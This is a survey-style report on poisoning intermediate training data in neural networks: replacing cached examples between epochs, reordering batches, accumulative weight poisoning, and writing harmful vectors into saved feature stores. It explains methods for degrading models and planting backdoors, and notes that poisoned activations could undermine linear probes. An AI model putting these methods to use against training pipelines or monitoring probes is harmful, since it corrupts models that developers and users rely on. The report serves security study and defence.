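# Poisoning intermediate training data: attacks on stored examples, features and activations that need no knowledge of the architecture

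## What intermediate training data is and who can reach it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts the data a machine learning model learns from, so that the model performs badly or misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Most research on it concerns the source dataset, meaning the images, texts or records that a developer collects before training. A neural network learns from that dataset indirectly. Software first loads, decodes and groups the examples, and the network's layers turn each example into a succession of new numbers. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned.

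Intermediate training data is everything that training reads or produces between the source dataset and the weight update. It includes examples in memory, features saved to disk for reuse, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and teacher outputs, which are one network's predictions that a second network learns to imitate. An attacker who can write to any of these can poison a network even if its source dataset is clean.

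### One training example, from disk to weight update

*Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of training examples on current hardware. A photograph of a dog in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled images, starts as a compressed file of roughly 112 KiB. The operating system reads the file and may keep a copy in the page cache, an area of main memory for recently used files. A library decodes the file into an array of pixel values, and preprocessing crops and rescales the array. A data loader, usually several parallel processes, collects the results into a batch, which then moves to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). The photograph has therefore existed in several forms in main memory before any layer of the network processes it.

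The forward pass comes next. Write $a_0$ for the pixel values and $W_l$ for the weights of layer $l$. A simple fully connected layer computes

$$z_l = W_l\,a_{l-1}, \qquad a_l = \sigma(z_l),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed function applied to each number. The vector $a_l$ is the activation of the layer: the numbers it outputs for this input. The last activation gives the prediction, and a loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction lies from the label "dog". Training then works backwards. It computes the activation gradient $g_l = \partial L / \partial a_l$ for the last layer, then for the one before it, and so on to the first. The gradient for the weights of a layer is

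$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = \big(g_l \odot \sigma'(z_l)\big)\,a_{l-1}^{\top},$$

with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. An optimizer averages this over the batch and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

The weight change thus depends on the incoming activation and the gradient passed back. If either is wrong, the weight update is wrong, even if the photograph, the label and the training code are all intact. For example, the most common choice of $\sigma$, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0, z)$ and has a derivative of zero for negative $z$. If an error pushes $z$ below zero, the unit outputs zero and its incoming weights receive no correction from that example. If this happens for every example, the unit stops learning, which engineers call a dying ReLU.

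*Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training* (Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2020) describes training as many passes, or epochs, through the dataset. Each epoch should use every item exactly once, in a new random order and with new random preprocessing, so that no transformed item is used twice. A processed copy of the photograph is then used for only one training step, so an attacker who alters it corrupts a single weight update and must tamper with the data again to corrupt another.

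Real systems keep copies for longer, though how long varies with the software. TensorFlow has a dataset library that by default caches datasets smaller than 250 MiB if the files come in a fixed order or as a single piece. MONAI, a framework for medical imaging, has a dataset class that runs the non-random part of preprocessing once and saves the results to a directory for later epochs. When the source is on remote storage, the first epoch may download it and later epochs read the local copy, as Mohan and colleagues describe. PyTorch's basic dataset class does no caching of its own. It usually loads and transforms each sample afresh, according to a reply in the forum thread *Complicated transform makes Pytorch dataloader extremely slow*. Fast training doesn't require a large store in memory either. Andersen and colleagues found that language and speech models trained at full speed with main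 memory capped at 1 and 5 GiB. An attacker can therefore expect to find the whole dataset in memory between epochs only on some systems.

### Points of entry

| Where | What is there | How long one alteration lasts | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local or in-memory copy of the dataset | Examples, as files or decoded | Until the software rebuilds the copy | Malware or an insider on the training server |
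| Store of features or teacher outputs | Results of another network, kept for reuse | Every later use | Anyone with write access, or the supplier of the store |
| Batch | Processed examples, their labels and their order | One weight update | Malware, an insider, a tampered loading library |
| Inside a layer | Activations during computation | One pass | Someone able to cause hardware faults, or to change the training code |
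| Between machines | Activations or embeddings going forward, gradients coming back | One exchange | A participant in joint training |

The third column concerns the data only. Whatever the altered data did to the weights stays there unless later training undoes it.

Malware and insiders account for the first three rows. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) argued in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* that tampering with files and running memory is routine for ordinary malware, while calculating gradients on the victim's machine is not. They were writing about finished models on users' devices, which are generally easier to break into than training servers, but training servers are vulnerable too. PyTorch's default format for checkpoints, the saved states from which training can resume, allows a file to execute code when loaded, and Andersen and colleagues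 note the risk with files from untrusted sources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control over source code, including third-party libraries, among the capabilities of attackers on machine learning.

It is hard to judge how likely such access is. In *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*, Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023) replace parts of stored examples between epochs. They stress that developers rarely monitor these data structures and that the servers holding them allow little physical access. But limited access also keeps attackers out, and the paper does not explain how its attacker gets write permission. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, calls sabotage of training infrastructure "quite plausible" in an intense race between the United States and China. The sabotage it describes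 would introduce bugs and inefficiencies that slow development, which is a different aim from poisoning but needs much the same access.

An insider may not need to alter any data. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attacked the order of the examples, assuming a compromised training service or an insider who knows the model and the data. Their method picks examples one at a time, choosing the one that most lowers the sum of a layer's weights, to drive ReLU units below zero. Placing 100 chosen examples ahead of the rest of the 60,000 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of less than one point could be partly chance.

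Hardware faults are a narrower route to this data. Qi and colleagues mention earlier experiments that used a laser beam to flip memory bits in embedded systems, but consider this far from a realistic way to attack ordinary users. Most fault attacks have targeted the weights of trained models. Breier and colleagues extended them to training in 2022 by disturbing the outputs of ReLU units.

Joint training widens access to intermediate data the most, because a participant can attack without breaking in. In split learning, two or more parties divide the layers of one network and train it together. One party runs an example through its own layers and sends the resulting activation vector, its embedding, to the next. The receiving party finishes the forward pass, computes the loss if it holds the labels, and returns the activation gradient so that the sender's layers can learn. In the vertical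 form, the parties hold different features of the same people or items. For example, a bank and a retailer might each hold records on the same customers, while a server holds the labels. Papers also call the activations that cross the split, the cut-layer activations, "smashed data".

Pipeline parallelism has a similar flow, but it is used because the network is too large or too slow for one machine. Consecutive groups of layers, called stages, run on different machines, which pass activations forward and gradients back. An attacker still has to break in if one company owns all the machines, but any volunteer or rented computer that runs a stage can send false activations or gradients.

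In federated learning, the better-known form of joint training, each client trains on its own data and sends model updates to a server, so each client has a model to study. A party to split learning, however, may hold only its own layers. An attacker in that position normally doesn't know the rest of the architecture, and may be unable to use an attack that requires that knowledge.

### Aims and measures

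Two aims recur in this literature. An availability attack makes the trained model perform worse overall. A backdoor attack makes the model do what the attacker wants when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, but leaves its behavior on ordinary inputs unchanged. The standard example is BadNets (2017), in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. NIST treats targeted poisoning as a separate aim, which is to change the model's predictions for a few particular inputs and needs no trigger.

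NIST points out that developers can usually detect availability attacks by monitoring standard performance metrics, because those metrics measure the damage. An availability attack that goes undetected this way has therefore usually done only modest damage. Backdoor attacks avoid this trade-off between damage and stealth until someone finds the trigger.

These attacks also don't fit neatly into the usual division between data poisoning and model poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "data poisoning" for attacks that modify only the training data and leave the victim's training procedure unchanged, and "model poisoning" for attacks that modify the procedure. Swapping an image in a cache fits the first definition fairly well, while disturbing an activation in the middle of a layer is closer to the second, although the attacker never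 writes to the weights.

The basic measure of an attacker's effort is the poisoning rate, the share of training samples that the attacker alters. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), an attacker with rate $\rho$ replaces $\lfloor \rho n \rfloor$ of $n$ examples. Even a low rate can reduce accuracy. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images (about 0.33%) to the 60,000 of MNIST, all labelled with the same digit. For most choices of digit, accuracy after five epochs was 86 to 88%, against about 96% without the attack, though for a few digits it recovered. The rate is less informative when the attacker alters new samples throughout training, since a fresh 10% in every epoch soon adds up to much more than 10% of the dataset.

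The attack success rate measures a backdoor's effect as the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It means little without clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that assigned everything to the target class would score 100%. Qi and colleagues overwrote a narrow strip of weights in an image classifier and reached a success rate of 100% with a loss of 0.02% in clean accuracy.

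### What "gray-box" means

Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and researchers define the term in ways that contradict each other.

Al-qudah and colleagues call an attack gray-box when the attacker has access to either the network or the data. Their attacker can write to the stored training examples but knows nothing about the network's structure. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in nearly the same way, for an attacker who knows training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters. In *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), a study of poisoning against networks that learn one task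 after another, a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Liu and Ditzler call an attacker who does not know the architecture black-box, so the attack of Al-qudah and colleagues would be black-box under their definitions. Qi and colleagues define gray-box much as Liu and Ditzler do, for an attacker who needs the architecture but not the weights.

Surveys differ on what a gray-box attacker knows. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume knowledge of the architecture or a subset of the training data, so their definition covers attackers who know only one of the two. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) assumes the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training set, but not the defence.

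"Access" can mean the ability to read something or the ability to change it. NIST treats these separately, as knowledge and capability. An attacker on the training server may have a great deal of capability and almost no knowledge, which a single label such as "white-box" or "black-box" cannot express. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) concludes that any gray-box claim must state what the attacker does and does not know. This report uses "gray-box" for any kind of partial access or knowledge, and specifies which kind each time. An attack is architecture-agnostic if it works unchanged whatever the victim network's layers and connections.

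### Feature collision is a different attack

One well-known family of attacks sounds as if it belonged here and does not. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced poisoning by feature collision. The attacker picks a target image $t$, which the finished model should misclassify, and a base image $b$ from the class it should land in. The poison is the image

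$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives the activations of the layer before the output. The first term pulls the features of the poison towards those of the target. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps its pixels close to the base image, so that a human still labels it as the base class. Training on the poison then tends to drag the target across the boundary as well.

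In feature collision, the attacker changes only the pixels. The features change only because the network computes them from the pixels, so the attacker must know the model and its parameters to solve for $p$. Zhao and colleagues therefore class the attack as a modification of inputs.

The experiments show that the attack works much better when training leaves the features unchanged. With every layer frozen except the last, one poison image among 1,800 clean ones succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The success rate here is the share of poisoning attempts that worked, whereas in backdoor research it is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works. When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers of a smaller network train, the early layers adapted and moved a single poison image's features back among those of its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poison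 images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Someone who can write to a store of saved features does not have to solve such an equation, because they can put a vector of their choice straight into the record without a copy of $f$. However, they need access to the store, whereas someone poisoning images can leave a picture on the web and wait for a data collector to pick it up. An image poisoner who does not know the victim's network can also partly compensate by crafting the poison on a surrogate model, trained as a stand-in for that network, though the poison may not transfer.

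## Replacing stored training examples between epochs

An attacker with write access to the stored training examples can replace some of them after each epoch, before training reads them again. Al-qudah and colleagues proposed this attack in 2023 and believed it was the first to run between epochs. They tested it on networks that identify people from images of their eyes.

The attack alters stored images, whereas Breier and colleagues disturbed activations. The word "physical" in the paper's title refers to patches that depict real objects, and the attacker does not need to touch the server.

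### How the attack works

Suppose the store holds $s$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The first epoch runs on clean data. The attacker then selects a share $\alpha$ of the images at random and replaces each selected $x_i$ with $g(x_i)$, where

$$g(x)_{u,v} = \begin{cases} x'_{u,v} & \text{if } (u,v) \in A \\ x_{u,v} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the position of a pixel, $A$ is the area to overwrite, and $x'$ is the picture that supplies the new pixels. The labels do not change. Training uses the altered store in the next epoch, and the attacker later draws a new selection and repeats the procedure. An image can appear only once in a selection but can be selected again later.

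A second parameter, $\beta$, sets the number of epochs between poisoning rounds. With $\beta = 1$, a round follows every epoch. Al-qudah and colleagues define $\beta$ equal to the total number of epochs as a single round after the first epoch.

They tried two versions of $g$. The patch version overwrites a small area of random size and position with pixels from a picture of a human eye, which they chose because it resembles the training images. They did not try to optimize the patch. The whole-image version replaces the entire image with one from the training set.

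The description of the whole-image version is ambiguous. The selected images are "replaced with another randomly selected image from the training set", which could mean a different replacement for each image or one picture copied over all of them. These would cause different kinds of damage. Al-qudah and colleagues describe the resulting training set as "highly redundant", which fits the second reading better.

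The attacker needs no weights, gradients or description of the network but, contrary to the abstract, does need some knowledge of the training data. The patch attacker knows that the images show eyes, and the whole-image attacker copies pictures from the dataset. Both also need to know how the store encodes an image and when an epoch ends. The attacks also require training to reread the same stored copies, which happens only on some systems.

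The attacker leaves the source dataset intact, so a developer who inspects it before or after training will find nothing wrong. Comparing hashes of the stored copy between epochs would reveal that it had changed, but Al-qudah and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

### How the altered share grows

The altered images stay in the store, so the damage accumulates. In any one round an image escapes selection with probability $1-\alpha$. The attacker draws afresh each time, so it escapes $k$ rounds with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$, and the expected altered share after $k$ rounds is

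$$1-(1-\alpha)^k.$$

Al-qudah and colleagues trained for ten epochs. With $\beta = 1$, nine rounds can affect the network, because the stored examples are not used after the tenth epoch. The table gives the altered share in the last epoch and the average over all ten epochs, including the clean first one. The last column gives the average if the attacker alters the stored examples only once, after the first epoch.

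| $\alpha$ | Altered in the last epoch, round after every epoch | Average over ten epochs, round after every epoch | Average over ten epochs, single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 20% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 35% | 9% |
| 15% | 77% | 46% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 87% | 55% | 18% |

Al-qudah and colleagues stopped at 20% because, they wrote, this is typically the highest poisoning percentage in the literature. But when an attacker poisons 20% of a dataset before training, the poisoned share stays at 20% in every epoch. In the paper's strongest setting, that share reaches 87% by the end of training, so "20% poisoning" greatly understates how much poisoned data the network sees.

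The same arithmetic complicates their finding that frequent attacks do more damage. At equal $\alpha$, a round after every epoch delivers about three to four times as much altered data as a single round. A fairer test would compare frequent rounds at 5% with a single round at 20%, whose averages are nearly equal (20% and 18%). If the frequent attack still did more harm, the timing or the changing selection would matter apart from the amount of altered data.

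### The iris experiments

Al-qudah and colleagues used 37,912 images from CASIA Iris Subject Ageing, a Chinese collection. The images were recorded in 2009 with one model of sensor and show the left and right eyes of 48 people. Some people wear glasses or have their eyes partly closed, and some images are very dark. Testing used 100 images per person, which leaves about 33,000 for training. A round that replaces 20% of the training images therefore replaces roughly 6,600.

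Al-qudah and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers, DenseNet, VGG and Xception, using the same attack code for each. They measured the average change in loss from epoch to epoch, the average probability that the network gives its chosen class on test images, the fall in F-score, and the added training time. The F-score combines the share of the network's identifications of a person that are correct with the share of that person's images that it finds. They averaged it over the 48 people.

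With a round after every epoch and $\alpha$ of 10% or more, the average loss change was positive in every experiment, so the loss ended higher than it began. With a single round, the loss still fell, but more slowly than in clean training. The network's confidence dropped by up to 15.37% for DenseNet, 14.68% for VGG and 24.88% for Xception, and the F-score fell by an average of 1.2%, 1.9% and 1.5% respectively. The attack added at most 63 seconds to training.

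The Xception figure comes from the whole-image version at 20% with a round after every epoch. A single round at the same percentage lowered confidence by only 5%. Repeating the rounds made the drop about five times as large, but it also made the altered share in the last epoch a little over four times as large (87% against 20%), which could account for most of the difference.

The abstract reports the largest drops in confidence but the average drops in F-score. The averages include mild settings, such as a single round at 5%, so they make the attack look stealthier than it was at full strength. F-score fell most for VGG at 20%, with whole-image replacement after every epoch. Because Al-qudah and colleagues count a small F-score loss as stealth, this result suggests the opposite of their conclusion that stealth, like effectiveness, increases with the strength of the attack.

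### What the measures can show

The average loss change carries less information than its name suggests. If $\ell_i$ is the loss at epoch $i$ and $E$ is the number of epochs, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{i=1}^{E}(\ell_i-\ell_{i-1}) = \frac{\ell_E-\ell_0}{E-1}.$$

The measure uses only the first and last losses, so a run whose loss swings wildly gets the same score as a smooth run with the same endpoints. It therefore cannot show the "noisy and unstable training" that Al-qudah and colleagues infer from it. They also describe a positive value as a flipped sign of the "loss gradient", but in machine learning that term normally means the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, which the attack does not reverse. Training still adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, but on data that the attacker keeps changing.

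A rising loss may reflect the altered data more than any damage to the network. When the attacker replaces a whole image but keeps its label, the label usually names the wrong person, which amounts to label noise. No classifier can predict random labels, so loss computed on the altered training set should rise even if the network still recognizes every iris correctly. Al-qudah and colleagues do not state whether they computed the loss on training images or held-out images.

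Label noise would also explain why confidence fell so much more than the F-score. If each selected image gets its own random replacement, and the 48 people have roughly equal numbers of images, then in the last epoch of the strongest attack about 15% of the pictures of a given person still carry the right name, and each of the 47 wrong names appears on about 1.8%. The right name is still about eight times as common as any other, so a network that learned these frequencies would usually name the right person, but with little confidence.

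If each round instead copies one picture over all the selected images, nine pictures end up filling 87% of the store, under the names of all 48 people. The network cannot learn a consistent name for those nine, but the other images, which would number about 4,400 or roughly 90 per person, are still correctly labelled. The network would also have seen many more correctly labelled images in earlier epochs, so here too the F-score could stay high while the loss rose.

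The patch version does not mislabel anyone if enough of the original eye stays visible. Developers sometimes deliberately cover random parts of training images to stop a network from relying on a single detail. It therefore makes sense that whole-image replacement did more harm than the patch when Al-qudah and colleagues repeated the attack after every epoch, though the two versions had similar effects after a single round.

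The harm to a real access system is difficult to estimate because Al-qudah and colleagues did not measure how often such a system would reject authorized people or admit strangers. A door that opens only when the network is sufficiently confident might turn away more authorized people after the attack, which would be a serious failure even though the F-score barely changed. The attack did little damage as measured by the F-score alone, which is largely why it escaped notice.

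They also did not compare it with poisoning the same images before training, so the experiments cannot show what the attacker gains by waiting. Timing matters in some settings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 20 poisoned samples at the beginning of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, were enough to plant a backdoor, while 20 at the end were not. Poison worked best when spread evenly, and enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. In the iris attack, the training data starts clean and the poison is most concentrated at the end, with no clean training afterwards. Planting a backdoor in a language model is too different from generally damaging an iris classifier to predict whether poisoning the images before training would do more or less damage.

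The attack is architecture-agnostic in the sense that its code never touches the network. Whether it does similar harm to every network has to be tested, and the evidence comes from only three networks on one dataset. All three are convolutional, meaning that they process images by sliding small filters across them, yet the largest drop in confidence still varied from about 15% to 25%. According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), the power to make arbitrary changes to a training dataset gives an attacker only the weaker power to "influence" the resulting model. The iris attacker has complete control over the selected images but cannot check how they affect the network.

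No one appears to have published an independent replication. Two older lines of research give some idea of what an attacker in a similar position can achieve. In one, the attacker changes less of the data, and in the other, the attacker knows more about the model.

### Changing only the order of the data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker can do great damage by controlling which examples enter which batch, and when, without altering any of them. The attacker's code could be in the operating system, the disk, the distributed storage manager or the software that fetches data ahead of time.

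Training usually assumes that batches arrive in random order. Let $\theta_1$ be the weights at the start of an epoch and $\eta$ the size of each step. For the loss on batch $j$, let $d_j$ be the gradient at $\theta_1$ and $H_j$ the matrix of second derivatives there. After $N$ batches the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j} d_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j} H_j \Big(\sum_{k<j} d_k\Big).$$

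The first sum doesn't depend on the order of the batches, but the last term does, because each step changes the weights used to compute the next gradient. An attacker can choose an order that makes this term move the weights in a harmful direction.

Calculating that term directly takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model, so Shumailov and colleagues used a shortcut. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data along unchanged, records it, and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. After that, the attacker ranks examples by the surrogate's loss and supplies them in an unfavorable order, for instance from easiest to hardest. The surrogate can be much weaker than the victim model. To attack a ResNet-18, a modern image classifier, they used LeNet-5, a far smaller and older design.

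On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean ResNet-18 reached 90.5% test accuracy. Reordering whole batches without changing their contents reduced this to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker moved individual examples between batches, the best accuracy was 26% to 31%. The network reached this in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only collecting data, and afterwards did little better than guessing.

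The milder version is probably harder to recognize as an attack. Accuracy on the training data stayed above 99% while test accuracy fell by about 12 points, which looks like ordinary overfitting, where a network memorizes its examples and fails to generalize. Stale data may have caused much of the loss, because in this version the attacker kept supplying the examples recorded in the first epoch. When Shumailov and colleagues resampled the data every epoch, reordering whole batches cost at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, but moving examples between batches remained destructive.

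The effect also varied with the task. On AG News, a collection of news articles labeled by topic, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than one point at the smallest batch size, while moving articles between batches lowered it by 1.6 to 34 points.

An attacker may need only a short period of access. In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only during the tenth epoch, then let training continue normally. In the worst case, where each batch contained a single class, the network had still not fully recovered 90 epochs later. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss left the network about 3% worse at epoch 100.

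The attacker in Li and colleagues' study knew the whole model but controlled at most the first 100 positions in the sequence, and did much less damage. When the attacker controlled only 20 positions, accuracy after one epoch was no lower than in clean training. How much of the sequence the attacker controls may therefore matter more than detailed knowledge of the network, though the two studies used different models and datasets.

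An attacker can also plant a backdoor by reordering the training data, but not by replacing images at random. Shumailov and colleagues computed the gradient that a batch of images with a trigger would produce. They then drew 300 random batches of ordinary, correctly labelled images and kept the one whose gradient was closest. Training on that batch moves the weights roughly as the images with the trigger would have.

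The attack success rate depended heavily on the trigger. With batches of 32, a pattern covering the whole image reached 91% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could use the victim model itself and 56% with a surrogate, though both rates varied widely between target classes. With batches of 128, the rates were 69% and 68%. A trigger of nine white lines reached only 18% with a surrogate, compared with 11% for a model with no backdoor. Placing the trigger directly in the training images and changing their labels gave a success rate of more than 99%.

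*Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) moves the attack into the code for data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training images to help a network generalize. One version replaces reordering with AugMix, a standard augmentation technique. The attacker can adjust the augmentation by gradient descent until the image produces the desired gradient, instead of relying on chance to find a suitable batch. This version outperformed the backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues, and the images and labels still look legitimate.

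Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to prove where the randomness in their data order came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) makes a similar argument about trainers who might cheat. If a random order is set only after trainers have chosen the data, they cannot prepare examples that produce a particular gradient, because they do not yet know what the weights will be when each example is used. This does not protect against malware in the data loader unless someone also checks that training followed the promised order.

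### Building up the damage in the weights

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Pang, Yang and colleagues studied models that keep learning from a stream of new data, such as recommendation systems. The owner of such a model may monitor its accuracy and stop training if it falls. The attacker therefore prepares the model over many updates without much visible harm, then makes its accuracy collapse in a single step.

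The preparation relies on a property of gradients. Let $L_{\text{val}}$ be the loss on ordinary data and $S$ the final batch. One training step on $S$ changes the general loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla L_S(\theta).$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and learning from $S$ improves the model in general. The attacker alters earlier batches to move the weights to a point where the product is strongly negative, while limiting how far accuracy falls along the way. Learning from $S$ then harms the model, even if $S$ is clean.

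In the best-known result, one update on a clean batch cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 27.66%, after 1,000 updates of preparation. That figure comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the gradients. When Pang and colleagues altered only images, by amounts hard to see, the largest drop was about 12 points. Without preparation, the same kind of poisoned batch lowered accuracy by under 3 points.

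Pang and colleagues measure the dose of poison as the poisoned share of all the data fed to the model, including the clean data from before the attack. Two fully poisoned epochs after 40 clean ones give $2/42$, or 4.76%. By the same measure, the strongest iris attack poisoned 55%. The gap is large, but the two percentages do not compare efficiency on equal terms, because Pang and colleagues' model had already finished most of its training and their attacker could aim each change.

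To calculate changes this precisely, the attacker needs the current weights, the gradients and the derivatives of those gradients, and must track the model as it learns. The attack by Al-qudah and colleagues needs none of this, but their attacker cannot tell whether a round has had no effect or has ruined the model so obviously that the owner will stop training.

The two attacks also accumulate damage in different places. Restoring a clean copy of the iris images stops the poisoning, and further training might repair the network. The attack by Pang and colleagues first puts a weakness in the weights, which even clean data can then trigger. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) addresses how to detect this second attack, which is difficult because its effect is spread over many states of the model, without conspicuous changes to any one sample.

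The recent attack most similar to the iris attack targets examples that are kept for more than one round of training. In class-incremental learning, a network learns new classes in stages, and many methods keep a small "exemplar set" of old examples to stop it from forgetting earlier classes. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, published in 2025, describes attacks on that set. The attacker has no interactive access to the target model, crafts the poison with surrogate models, and uses data that do not overlap with the victim's training or test data. The experiments found significant vulnerabilities across a range of learning algorithms. An exemplar set is an attractive target because it is small and the network reuses it at every later stage, so each altered example has much more influence than one iris image among 33,000.

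## Poisoning saved features, replayed activations and teacher outputs

An exemplar set holds ordinary examples, which the network processes again each time it uses them. Many pipelines instead save the results of that processing, mainly to avoid repeating it. A developer who needs a classifier for a new task often takes a large network that someone else has trained, freezes its weights, and trains only a small classifier on the features it produces. The frozen network always gives the same features for the same image, so the developer can compute them once and reuse them in every epoch. A network that learns in stages may reuse saved activations instead of old examples, and a network that imitates a teacher may train on the teacher's saved outputs.

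### Why the range of a feature matters

Suppose a classifier averages the saved features of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. One class has 100 saved vectors. An attacker overwrites five of them with the same vector of length $M$, and the other 95 average zero. The class mean then moves by

$$\frac{5M}{100} = 0.05M.$$

If the nearest other class's mean is 10 away, a vector of length 10 moves the poisoned mean by only 0.5, which hardly matters. But once $M$ exceeds 200, a typical member of the poisoned class is closer to the other class's mean than to its own, so the classifier mislabels it.

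An attacker who alters images cannot choose $M$ so freely. A pixel usually has a value between 0 and 255, and the network limits what features such pixels can produce. A saved feature is a number in a file, and unless the pipeline enforces a limit, only the number format restricts its size. If the pipeline scales every vector to length 1 before averaging, the same five vectors move the mean by only 0.05.

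### Features that no image produces

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much an attacker gains by writing features directly. They wanted to poison images and found it easier to choose harmful features first, then look for images that produce them. Their attack has three stages.

In the first stage, the attacker shifts the weights of a trained linear classifier in a direction that increases its loss. The resulting weights $\hat\omega$, which perform badly, are the target parameters.

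In the second stage, the attacker looks for poisoned features $\zeta$ that will make training end at $\hat\omega$. If $f(\mu)$ stands for the features of the clean data, the attacker minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\omega L(f(\mu);\hat\omega) + \nabla_\omega L(\zeta;\hat\omega)\big\|_2^2 .$$

When this reaches zero, the gradient from the poison cancels the gradient from the clean data, so training on both leaves the weights at $\hat\omega$. The usual loss of a linear classifier is convex, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, so training should approach $\hat\omega$ from any starting point.

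The third stage turns the features back into images. For each poisoned feature, the attacker searches for an image $\nu$ that produces it and also resembles a real training image $\mu'$:

$$\min_\nu \; \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|f(\nu)-\zeta\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\mu'-\nu\|_2^2 .$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the image closer to the original.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with two frozen networks, a ResNet-18 trained on the same images without labels and a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Without poisoning, accuracy was 89.71% with the ResNet-18 and 93.03% with the ResNet-50. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker added 1,500 poisoned items to the 50,000 clean ones, a ratio of 3%.

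| What the attacker adds | Loss with ResNet-18 | Loss with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors, written directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images with no limit on pixel values | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images from the third stage, kept close to real ones ($\beta = 0.25$) | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Images optimized without the three stages, kept close to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |

Requiring the features to come from plausible images thus removed most of the damage with ResNet-18. The third stage seems to have done better with ResNet-50, but 181 of the 1,500 images had abnormally large pixel values. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the damage fell from 21.53 to 7.21 points. With ResNet-18, even 50,000 poisoned images from the third stage did only 20.54 points of damage, much less than 1,500 vectors did.

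The direct attack's poisoned features were only slightly larger than normal ones at 3%, and were within the normal range at 20% or more. A limit on feature size would therefore stop the crude attack on class means but probably not this one.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shafahi and colleagues, whose feature collisions worked best when all layers but the last were frozen. The results probably differ because a feature collision imitates the features of a real image, so the attacker knows that some image produces them. Lu and colleagues instead chose features for their effect on training, and there may be no natural-looking image that produces them.

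Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training data, the frozen network with its weights, and the training procedure. They treated direct injection only as an intermediate step because it "may not be realistic". But an attacker with write access to a feature store could stop after the second stage. The first two stages use the frozen network only to get the clean features, which the store already contains. An attacker who can also read the store and the labels could presumably carry out both stages without knowing the network's architecture, although they would have to know or guess that the features go to a linear classifier. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

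The same reasoning applies to linear probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's saved activations to detect some property of what it is processing. A linear probe has the same form as the classifier in these experiments, so poisoned activations could make it unreliable. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler components, also learn from saved activations. However, they use a different loss and no labels, so the attack would need a new design.

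### Replayed activations

Replay is the reuse of stored data, such as an exemplar set, in later training. *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (Pellegrini et al., 2019) proposes storing activations instead of inputs so that small devices such as phones can keep learning. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) applies the idea to image generators.

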